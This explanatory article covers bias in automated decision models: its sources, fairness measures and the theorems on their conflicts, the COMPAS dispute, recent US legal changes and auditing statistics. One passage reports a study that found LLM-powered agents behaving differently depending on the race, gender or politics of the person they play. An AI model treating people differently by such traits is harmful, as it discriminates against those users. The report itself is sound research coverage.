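# Detecting and reducing bias in automated decision models: audits, domain experts and the limits of corrections

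## What does it mean for a decision model to be biased?

A decision model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose output decides, or helps staff to decide, how an organisation treats a person. Banks use decision models to approve loans, employers to choose whom to interview, welfare offices to pick claims for fraud investigation, and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. In everyday speech, a model is biased when it works systematically against a group, such as women or an ethnic minority. The problem is older than algorithmic fairness, the fairly young research field that studies it. Between 1982 and 1986, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a computer program that imitated the school's past admissions. The program shut out as many as 60 women and applicants from ethnic minorities a year because it reproduced the admissions staff's existing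 preference.

*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, explains that bias can enter at any point in a project, from the choice of problem to the daily use of the finished system. An invented lender can serve as an example.

### From past records to a decision

Suppose the lender makes small personal loans and wants a model to sort the applications. It has records of 10,000 past loans, each listing the borrower's income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode. These are the *features*, the information the model will take as input. The lender also has to choose a *target*, the quantity the model will predict. It wants to know whether an applicant will repay the loan, but its accounts system records whether a borrower ever paid more than 30 days late, so the lender uses that as the target. Each past borrower's recorded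 value, late or not late, is that borrower's *label*.

During *training*, a program adjusts the model's internal weights until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then converts a new applicant's features into a *score*, here the estimated chance of a late payment. The lender sets a *threshold* of 15 per cent, which determines the *action* taken. An applicant who scores below the threshold gets the loan. If the score is above it, the file goes to a loan officer with a recommendation to refuse, and the officer makes the final decision.

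Each of these steps offers a way in for bias.

The target may not measure what matters. People on seasonal wages often pay late but still repay in full, so a model that correctly predicts late payment can mislead a lender who wants to know whether they will repay. If seasonal work is more common in one ethnic group, the lender's choice of target puts that group at a disadvantage. The best-known real case is a US health-risk score whose target was the cost of care instead of the need for it. A measurable target that stands in for what one wants to know is called a *proxy*. The literature also uses this word for a feature that carries information about group membership.

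The people who recorded the labels may have been biased. At the invented lender, clerks phone some customers on day 28 to remind them of the deadline, but not others. Two borrowers who behave identically then get different labels, and the model is trained on both labels as if they were facts about the borrowers.

The lender also doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, because it only learns how a loan turns out if it makes the loan. If its officers used to refuse most minority applicants, perhaps 500 of the 10,000 records concern minority borrowers. The model's estimates for that group then rest on few cases, and those cases are unusual because a sceptical officer approved them. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), several US federal agencies list unrepresentative data and data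 with historical bias first among possible sources of discrimination. They also name opacity, which can keep even a system's developer from knowing whether it is fair, and design based on flawed assumptions about the setting in which people will use it.

A decision threshold can do harm even when the risk scores are good. Suppose loans are profitable up to a default risk of 17 per cent, but the lender rejects everyone above 15 per cent. The lender gains nothing by rejecting applicants between 15 and 17 per cent. If one in twenty majority applicants and one in five minority applicants fall in that range, minority applicants are four times as likely to be rejected needlessly.

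Finally, staff may introduce a bias that is not in the model by following its recommendations selectively. For example, an officer might overrule recommendations to refuse applicants who remind him of himself, but follow them for everyone else.

### Why deleting race or sex does not remove bias

Removing group membership from a model's inputs, an approach researchers call "fairness through unawareness", does not prevent bias because other features carry the same information.

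In a hypothetical town with two postcodes, half of 1,000 past borrowers belong to the majority and half to a minority. Both groups repay equally well, but because of the clerks' selective phone calls, 10 per cent of majority borrowers and 20 per cent of minority borrowers are recorded as late in each postcode.

| | North | South | Both postcodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority borrowers | 400 | 100 | 500 |
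| of whom recorded late | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Minority borrowers | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| of whom recorded late | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Recorded late, both groups | 60 of 500 (12%) | 90 of 500 (18%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |

A model with ethnicity as its input would score every majority applicant at 10 per cent and every minority applicant at 20 per cent. At a threshold of 15 per cent, the lender would approve all majority applicants and no minority applicants. If the modeller deletes ethnicity and leaves only the postcode, the scores become 12 per cent for the North and 18 per cent for the South, so the lender approves applicants from the North and refuses those from the South. If new applicants live where past borrowers lived, 80 per cent of majority applicants and 20 per cent of minority applicants get a loan. The gap is narrower but still very wide, and it still has no basis in how people repay.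 The lender also now refuses majority applicants who live in the South, whom it would have approved before.

Deleting the postcode as well would help if it were the only feature, but real records have dozens. In the example, the postcode alone gives a correct guess of a person's group 80 per cent of the time. With three features that are each this accurate and are unrelated to one another within each group, guessing the group that most of them indicate is right about 90 per cent of the time. A modeller also cannot simply delete every feature that correlates with the group, because many have a legitimate use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the case of gender that correlates with education, where education is relevant to the task. In lending, income and existing debts likewise correlate with the group and are relevant to the decision.

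Leaving sex or another group attribute out of a model's inputs can introduce an error. Suppose a gap in employment usually means lost work for men and parental leave for women, and that only lost work predicts trouble repaying a loan. A model without sex among its inputs gives both kinds of gap the same weight, which overstates the risk for women with gaps. An organisation that keeps no record of group membership at all also makes it hard to find out how each group fares.

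### Three meanings of "bias"

Much disagreement about biased models comes from people using the word for different things.

Statisticians use bias to mean *systematic prediction error*, where scores are too high or too low for a group compared with what its members actually do. The postcode model is biased in this sense because its average score is 16.8 per cent for minority borrowers and 13.2 per cent for majority borrowers, although the two groups repay equally well.

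Newspapers and campaigners more often mean *unequal outcomes*, such as when a model approves loans for 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another. This kind of bias can be established by counting decisions, without knowing who would have repaid. *Unlawful discrimination* is a legal finding that depends on the statute, the reasons for a practice and sometimes intent.

Systematic error, unequal outcomes and unequal treatment can each occur without the others. If two groups repay at different rates, perhaps because one has lower wages, a model with no systematic error will still recommend loans to them at different rates. Equal outcomes can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group based on one feature and penalises it based on another, so that the two effects cancel in the totals while individuals still face different rules. A model with good overall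 accuracy can still be biased. For example, a credit model can raise total profit and still reject creditworthy minority applicants. In Ferrara's example, this happens because the training data reflect historical redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods.

### What the law forbids

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally treating a person worse because of race, sex or another characteristic that the law protects. *Disparate impact* means that a practice that appears neutral disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), from the law firm Parsons Behle, gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which may exclude more women than men and is lawful only if the business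 needs it.

EU law makes a similar distinction. *Direct discrimination* means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the rule or practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

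British law uses the EU's terms, which Leslie and colleagues treat as synonyms for the American terms. Their example of indirect discrimination is a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers, which disadvantages applicants of other nationalities however fluent they are.

Disparate impact matters most for decision models, because few modellers set out to harm anyone but many models produce unequal results. The US federal government has been retreating from this legal doctrine. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to remove it from their rules and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules for consumer credit, did so in a regulation that took effect on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* compares the old and new wording; it was published by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy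 group that opposes the change. Under the old wording, in place since the 1970s, a lender could break the law if a neutral practice had unequal effects, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. The new wording states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no such test. The rule still covers neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of that characteristic.

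Under the old regulation, the invented lender would have had to defend its postcode model, which had approval rates of 80 and 20 per cent. Under the new one, a claimant has to show that somebody picked the postcode in order to treat the groups differently. NCLC points out that other routes remain. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, several states have strong credit discrimination laws, and plaintiffs in Washington have asked a federal court to strike down the new regulation.

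Employment law has moved the same way, though less far. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, violate the Constitution because they pressure employers into racial discrimination. Under the opinion, claimants would also have to prove that a specific practice caused the unequal result and identify an equally effective alternative with a less unequal result. The opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, is unchanged, and private plaintiffs may still sue under it, according to Zheliabovskii (2026) in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. By October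 the EEOC had sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### Who takes part, and what an audit is

The *modeller* chooses the features and target, then trains and tests the model. At the invented lender, this is a data scientist who works for a software vendor and has never met a borrower. A *domain expert* has working knowledge of the field in which the decision is made. Here that is a loan officer, who could have told the modeller that seasonal workers pay late but in full. The *deploying organisation* is the lender, which buys the model, sets the threshold and instructs the staff. The *person decided about* sees very little of this. US law entitles refused loan applicants to specific reasons, and the 2026 regulation did not change that, but the reasons for one refusal don't show how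 other applicants fared.

It is an *auditor*'s job to find that out. The auditor may be an employee of the lender, a firm the lender hires, or an outsider such as a journalist or regulator. An *audit* is a systematic test of a model or its decisions against a stated standard. For example, an auditor might apply the four-fifths rule to last year's applications. This US rule of thumb flags cases where one group's approval rate is under 80 per cent of another's. A *correction*, also called mitigation or debiasing, is any change to the data, training, threshold or target that aims to reduce a measured disparity. The lender could, for instance, relabel its old records by one consistent rule, or predict unpaid debt instead of late payment.

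Modellers usually check a correction on a test set of past records that were not used in training. This measures bias in the model's output for the people in those records, which can differ from bias in the decisions that people receive. Suppose that after a correction the model recommends approval for 60 of every 100 applicants in each group. Officers then phone some of the majority applicants whom the model would refuse, and approve ten more per 100. They ask minority applicants for extra documents, and ten per 100 give up despite a favourable recommendation. The lender ends up lending to 70 of every 100 majority applicants and 50 of every 100 minority applicants, although the test result is still 60 for both groups. Officers can also make the decisions less biased than the model's output, for example if they know the local trades and approve seasonal workers whom the model marks down.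 Detecting either pattern requires a record of what the lender did with each application.

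## How is bias measured, and why do the measures conflict?

An organisation that records its model's predictions and the actual outcomes can compare the results across groups. The usual tool is a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts people by predicted and actual outcome. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to flag benefit claims that are likely to contain an error, for investigators to check. To test the model, investigators check the claims of 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, including claims the model did not flag.

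| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the claim, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Error in the claim, not flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Correct claim, flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Correct claim, not flagged | 300 | 720 |

The *base rate*, the share of claims that contain an error, is 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. Perhaps more people in group A have irregular wages, which are hard to report correctly.

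### Whose complaint each measure captures

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ whole group | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all correct claims | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |
| False negative rate | missed errors ÷ all claims with errors | 200/500 = 40% | 80/200 = 40% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 200/500 = 40% | 80/200 = 40% |
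| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 200/1,000 = 20% | 80/1,000 = 8% |

(Group A happens to have 500 correct claims, 500 claims with errors and 500 flagged claims. These are three different sets of people.)

The *selection rate* matters to a group that feels singled out. Members of group A can complain that the office investigates them two and a half times as often as members of group B.

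The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Here, 20 per cent of group B and 50 per cent of group A are selected for investigation, so the ratio is 20/50 = 0.4. A model fails the four-fifths rule if the ratio is below 0.8. In hiring, selection is a benefit, so a low ratio points to the disadvantaged group. An investigation is a burden, so being left alone is the favourable outcome, which happens to 50 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B. The ratio for that outcome is 50/80 = 0.63, and group A is the disadvantaged group. The choice of outcome can decide whether a model passes. If an office flags 10 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.5 for people flagged but 0.95 for people left alone, although the first group is investigated twice as often. Ferrara adds that a fixed cut-off doesn't account for chance in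 small groups, which is why auditors also use significance tests.

An honest claimant in group A will care about the *false positive rate*, because honest people in her group are four times as likely to face an investigation as honest people in group B.

The *false negative rate* concerns people the model should have flagged but missed. When a welfare office uses a model to find errors, the people whose errors it missed may be glad, and any complaint will come from taxpayers or from people whose own errors were caught. In a hospital that uses a model to allocate extra care, the sick patients the model missed are the ones with reason to complain.

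The *false discovery rate* is the share of flags that are wrong. Someone already under investigation might want to know it for his group, because it affects how strong a flag is as evidence against him. It also matters to investigators who don't want to waste visits. The share of flags that are right, 60 per cent in both groups here, is called *precision* or *positive predictive value* (PPV).

The *false positive share* is the percentage of everyone in a group who have correct claims but are investigated anyway. It equals the false positive rate times the share of the group with correct claims. In group A it is 20 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in group B. Amsterdam chose this measure for its own welfare model.

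Writers often confuse these measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as the share of flagged people whom a model flagged wrongly, which is the false discovery rate. In the example, the groups have equal false discovery rates, but their false positive rates differ by a factor of four.

### Calibration, and fairness to individuals

The measures above use a yes-or-no flag, while *calibration* concerns the score behind it. A given score should correspond to the same actual frequency in every group. If the model scores claimants at 30 per cent, then 30 per cent of them should turn out to have an error, whether they are in group A or group B. Calibration does not guarantee equal precision, because flagged people in one group may have higher scores than those in the other. If most flagged people in group A score around 60 per cent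 and most in group B around 90 per cent, flags will be right more often in group B, although each score means the same in both groups.

Two further ideas compare individuals. *Individual fairness* requires a model to treat similar people similarly. It is hard to define who counts as similar, and Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note that the 2012 paper best known for the idea did not provide a way to measure similarity. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that the decision about a person would have been the same if they had belonged to another group and everything that group membership influences had changed as well. Checking this requires a causal model of what membership influences, and some scholars doubt that anyone can separate group membership from its effects. In an example from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia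 of Philosophy, a model that has no data on sex learns that a mathematics degree predicts success as a programmer. If being steered towards mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man, the model is still using sex when it relies on the degree.

### The arithmetic of the conflict

As long as the base rates differ, the welfare office can't equalise the false positive rates and also keep the equal precision and equal false negative rates it already has.

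A precision of 60 per cent means two wrong flags for every three right ones. The model catches 60 per cent of errors, which is 300 people in group A and 120 in group B. It therefore wrongly flags 200 of the 500 honest claimants in group A (40 per cent) and 80 of the 800 in group B (10 per cent).

In general, if p is a group's base rate and FNR its false negative rate, the model rightly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Each right flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people with correct claims, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate:

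FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, its false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.4. In a group with a base rate of 0.2, it is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 0.1.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to show that if a model has equal precision for two groups with different base rates, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The only exception among models that get at least some flags right is a model that never flags anyone wrongly.

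Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They required calibration, the same average score in both groups for people with the predicted outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people without it. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. If p is the group's base rate, y the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it, then py + (1 − p)x = p, so x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). When y is 0.6, x has to be 0.4 at a base rate of 0.5 and 0.1 at a base rate of 0.2. Both averages can match across groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with y = 1 and x = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base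 rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

These theorems rule out equality on all the measures at once, apart from the special cases. If selection rates must also be equal, even perfect prediction is no longer an exception, since a perfect model would flag 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. The results also depend on the exact conditions. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, define a weaker condition related to calibration that is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases.

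The theorems allow one gap to narrow without another widening. Suppose the welfare office gives its model payroll data, and the model now catches 90 per cent of errors with a precision of 90 per cent in both groups. The false positive rates fall to 10 and 2.5 per cent, according to the formula, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 7.5. Precision and false negative rates remain equal across the groups, and the selection rates stay at 50 and 20 per cent.

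### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. It relies on a questionnaire that does not ask about race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of its use in Broward County, Florida, where courts consulted the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. The reporters obtained the scores through a public records request, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated every score above "low", meaning 5 or more, as a flag. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* yield these figures:

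| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (rearrested) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate (flagged) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |
| False positive share | 22% | 14% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were more likely to have been rated low risk.

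Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both races, since roughly 60 per cent of flagged defendants in each group were rearrested. It argued that unbiased scoring produces unequal error rates when groups have different distributions of scores. It also said those error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice, because a judge sees a score but cannot yet know who will reoffend. Other researchers found that the scores were also calibrated by race.

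ProPublica replied that the scores look different from the defendants' perspective. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not rearrested, and 349 of the 1,488 white ones. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that such a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. The measures are easy to confuse, and ProPublica did so in its reply. It gave 45 per cent as the share of flagged Black defendants who were misclassified, but that share was 37 per cent. The 45 per cent figure was the false positive rate, which is the share of Black defendants not rearrested who had been flagged.

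Northpointe also accused ProPublica of ignoring the difference in base rates. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it had accounted for this difference in a statistical model. Chouldechova made a similar check among defendants who were not rearrested. The odds of being flagged were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. These factors therefore explain only part of the gap.

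*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing mistake inflated the overall rearrest rate in the data from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. This distorts precision, on which Northpointe relied, but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica relied. A deeper problem is that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders of one race more often than those of another, every measure except the selection rate can mislead.

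Both sides were partly right. Because 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended in the recorded data, and precision was nearly equal for the two groups, some difference in error rates was unavoidable, but the courts could have had a smaller one. Chouldechova calculated that if precision had to be identical, lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level would mean missing about 70 per cent of Black defendants who reoffend. Allowing precision to differ by even five points made many more combinations of error rates possible, and she thought that accepting unequal precision might sometimes be better.

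### Should error rates be equal?

Supporters of equal error rates focus on how a model treats people who would have done nothing wrong. Chouldechova imagines a rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences then equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. If a flag added 12 months, then at the COMPAS false positive rates, Black defendants who do not reoffend would receive sentences about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants who do not reoffend.

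Corbett-Davies and Goel object that error rates reflect how risk is distributed within a group as well as how the group is treated. They propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, applying one threshold to everybody and, as a rule, accepting the resulting error rates. Suppose the threshold is 25 per cent. Most people with a 30 per cent risk will not offend, so a group with many members just above the threshold will have many false positives, even if everyone faces the same standard.

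In the Broward data, 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel find that if the best single threshold for detention is a 25 per cent risk, the best way to equalise false positive rates is to lower the threshold to 17 per cent for white defendants and raise it to 31 per cent for Black defendants. (They assign the 17 per cent threshold to Black defendants, but this contradicts their account, in which white defendants face the stricter standard.) A white defendant with a 20 per cent risk would then be detained, while a Black defendant with a 30 per cent risk would be released. They argue that if violent crime mostly hurts people in the offender's own community, Black communities would also be worse off.

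A false positive rate can also fall without anyone receiving better treatment. If 500 more honest people in group A applied for benefits and the model flagged none of them, the group's rate would drop from 40 to 20 per cent, but the same 200 people would face needless investigations. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a harsher case in which police arrest many more Black people for minor drug offences and courts release them as low risk. This policy hurts Black defendants but lowers their false positive rate. Making the model less accurate can also lower the rate. When Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk scores of Black defendants, false positive rates became equal only once those scores were barely better than chance.

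The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) with a thought experiment. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A model predicts heads if the labelled chance is above a half. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict, each room has 10 heads among its 20 people, so the base rates are equal. The false positive rate is 30 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, the false negative rates are 10 and 40 per cent, and precision is 75 and 60 per cent. Because the model violates ten of eleven proposed fairness criteria although nobody is treated unfairly because of their room, Hedden concludes that only the remaining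 criterion, calibration, can be a requirement of fairness.

Scholars dispute how much Hedden's coin example shows about real groups. Hedden himself points out that rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence how a coin lands, but he replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not strictly necessary for fairness. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a paper Hertweck co-wrote, which argues that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Grant, one of the critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that poor people who would repay a loan often lack the features that would prove it. Poverty itself then helps to cause the errors, and nothing in the coin example corresponds to this.

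The coin example shows that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, but Hedden accepts that they can still serve as a warning. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) similarly argues that all fairness measures can alert people to discrimination, but that modellers should not treat them as constraints to satisfy.

### Is calibration enough?

If risk scores are not calibrated, a judge or loan officer who treats equal scores equally will treat people with different risks alike. COMPAS scores were not calibrated by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of men. A woman who scored 7 was about as risky as a man who scored 5, so a judge who applied a single threshold would detain some women who were safer than some of the men released.

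A bank can also easily discriminate while using a calibrated score. Suppose it scores applicants by postcode alone. In one postcode, half the applicants have steady jobs and a 5 per cent risk of default, and the other half have a 35 per cent risk, so everyone there receives a score of 20 per cent. If two ethnic groups default equally often within each postcode, the score is calibrated for both. But if the bank refuses anyone who scores above 15 per cent, it will refuse every applicant from the area, including those with steady jobs, and if most of its minority applicants live there, it will refuse most of them. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining and conclude that calibration is desirable but a weak guarantee of fairness. An auditor would also need to check what information the bank left out.

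Hu disputes the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her argument, a score can be calibrated between Black and white people, or between men and women, but only a perfectly accurate score is calibrated across every group to which a person belongs. Calibration also compares scores with recorded outcomes, such as arrests, so it cannot reveal bias in whom the police arrest.

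### What a wrong decision costs

Choosing a measure means deciding which mistakes matter most, and that depends on what happens to people after the prediction. Corbett-Davies and Goel use these consequences to set the risk threshold for a decision. If the benefit of preventing a violent crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, a court should detain defendants whose risk is above 50 per cent. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

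The same mistake can harm some people more than others. Bail set too high may inconvenience a wealthy defendant but cause a poor one to lose his job. Long, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would therefore set different thresholds for groups that suffer different degrees of harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel also allow for that possibility, although they treat a single threshold as the natural starting point.

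Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or sex. Which people to compare, and so which measure to use, depends on what those features are. If only a future crime could justify detention, the people to compare are those who would not commit one, and the relevant measure is the false positive rate. If medical need justifies extra care, the people to compare are patients in need, and the relevant measure is the false negative rate. If no difference between people justifies an unequal outcome, as one might argue about who sees a job advertisement, the natural measure is the selection rate.

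On this approach, the welfare office's table can support opposite conclusions. If the office suspends payments while it investigates, a wrong flag may leave an honest family unable to pay its rent, and the false positive rates of 40 and 10 per cent are a serious inequality. If a flag instead brings an adviser who helps to correct the form before a debt builds up, the more serious mistake is to miss someone, and the model does this equally often in both groups, missing 40 per cent of the people with errors in each.

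## How do auditors test a model for discrimination?

An auditor's choice of test depends on what the organisation lets them see. A regulator may obtain records of past decisions. A researcher may only be able to send test cases to the model and read its outputs, while a firm the vendor hires may also see the source code.

### Comparing rates in decision records

With records of who applied and who got through, an auditor first compares selection rates. US enforcement guidance asks whether a gap is large enough to matter and whether chance could explain it. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, turn this guidance into two conditions. The impact ratio has to be below 0.8, and a statistic called z has to be at least 1.96 in either direction:

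z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the typical gap that chance would produce if the model treated the groups alike. A gap at least 1.96 times that size would then occur by chance about once in 20 tests.

Suppose a model recommends 120 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women for a warehouse job. The impact ratio is 40/60 = 0.67. The overall selection rate, p, is 0.5, so the denominator of z is 0.05 and z is 0.2/0.05 = 4. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. With the same rates but only 20 men and 20 women, z would be 1.3, and chance could plausibly explain the gap. In very large samples, even a small gap can produce a high z. If a model selects 50 per cent of 100,000 men and 49 per cent of 100,000 women, z is 4.5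 but the impact ratio is 0.98. This is why the guidance asks for both a low impact ratio and a high z.

### Which decisions belong in one test

The same employer uses a second model for an office job, and this one favours women.

| | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| Office job | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 | −4.0 |
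| Both jobs pooled | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 | 0 |

An auditor who pools the results for two jobs can find perfect equality even when the model for each job fails on its own. Bommasani and colleagues argue for testing each position separately, because US guidelines define discrimination job by job. When they did this for the clients of pymetrics, a vendor of game-based hiring tests, 10.6 per cent of positions failed for Black applicants, although the pooled ratios were all above 0.8.

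Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose 60 per cent of applicants are accepted for one job and 20 per cent for another, regardless of sex. If 300 of 400 men apply for the first job, 300 of 400 women apply for the second, and everyone else applies for the other job, the pooled acceptance rates are 50 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women. Neither model treats the sexes differently, but the pooled figures are still useful to someone who wants to know why so few women apply for the job that is easier to get.

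The right unit therefore depends on the question. Someone rejected for a job needs the figures for that job, while a vendor's client may want to know how often the vendor's models fail across all customers. Smaller units leave fewer people in each test. Bommasani and colleagues, following official guidance, left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race, so they could not have found bias in those positions.

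### Many tests and small subgroups

An auditor who tests 1,000 unbiased jobs at the 5 per cent significance threshold will get about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction is a crude remedy that divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It uses each test's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests, and flags that job and all those ranked before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged jobs at or below 5 per cent.

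For example, five jobs might have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.300. Without correction, the auditor flags the four below 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so three jobs remain. Bonferroni applies a limit of 0.01 to every job and leaves two. The best list depends on how it will be used. Bommasani and colleagues used Benjamini-Hochberg for their main results, but note that a regulator choosing whom to investigate might well use the uncorrected list.

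Testing combinations of characteristics makes the problem of many tests worse, but it can find differences that testing each characteristic separately misses. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and a model selects 70 white women, 70 Black men, 30 white men and 30 Black women. The selection rate is 50 per cent for each sex and for each race, even though Black women fare much worse than white women. But two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status already make 80 combinations. Among 2,400 applicants, the average combination has 30 people, and some have almost none.

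An auditor who searches 80 subgroups for the worst gap will always find one, even if it is due to chance. A sound approach is to search half of the records and then test only the suspicious subgroups on the other half. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* to look for everyday situations in which AI agents behave differently depending on the race, gender or politics of the person they are playing. If a situation produced no significant difference, the researchers generated a new one, up to three more times. With four attempts at a 5 per cent threshold, an unbiased case has a 19 per cent chance of showing a significant difference at least once. The researchers did not adjust for this, so they present their 506 cases as discoveries, not as an estimate of how common such bias is.

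### The outcome test

Unequal selection rates may reflect real differences between applicants, so auditors can compare applicants with similar recorded qualifications, such as credit score, income and savings. This comparison can still mislead if the loan officer knew something that isn't in the records. It can also hide discrimination if the auditor adjusts for a feature through which the discrimination operates, such as postcode.

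The economist Gary Becker proposed an *outcome test*, which looks at what happens after selection. If a lender holds minority applicants to a higher standard, minority applicants who barely qualify should repay more often than majority applicants who barely qualify. The test needs no data on how rejected applicants would have behaved.

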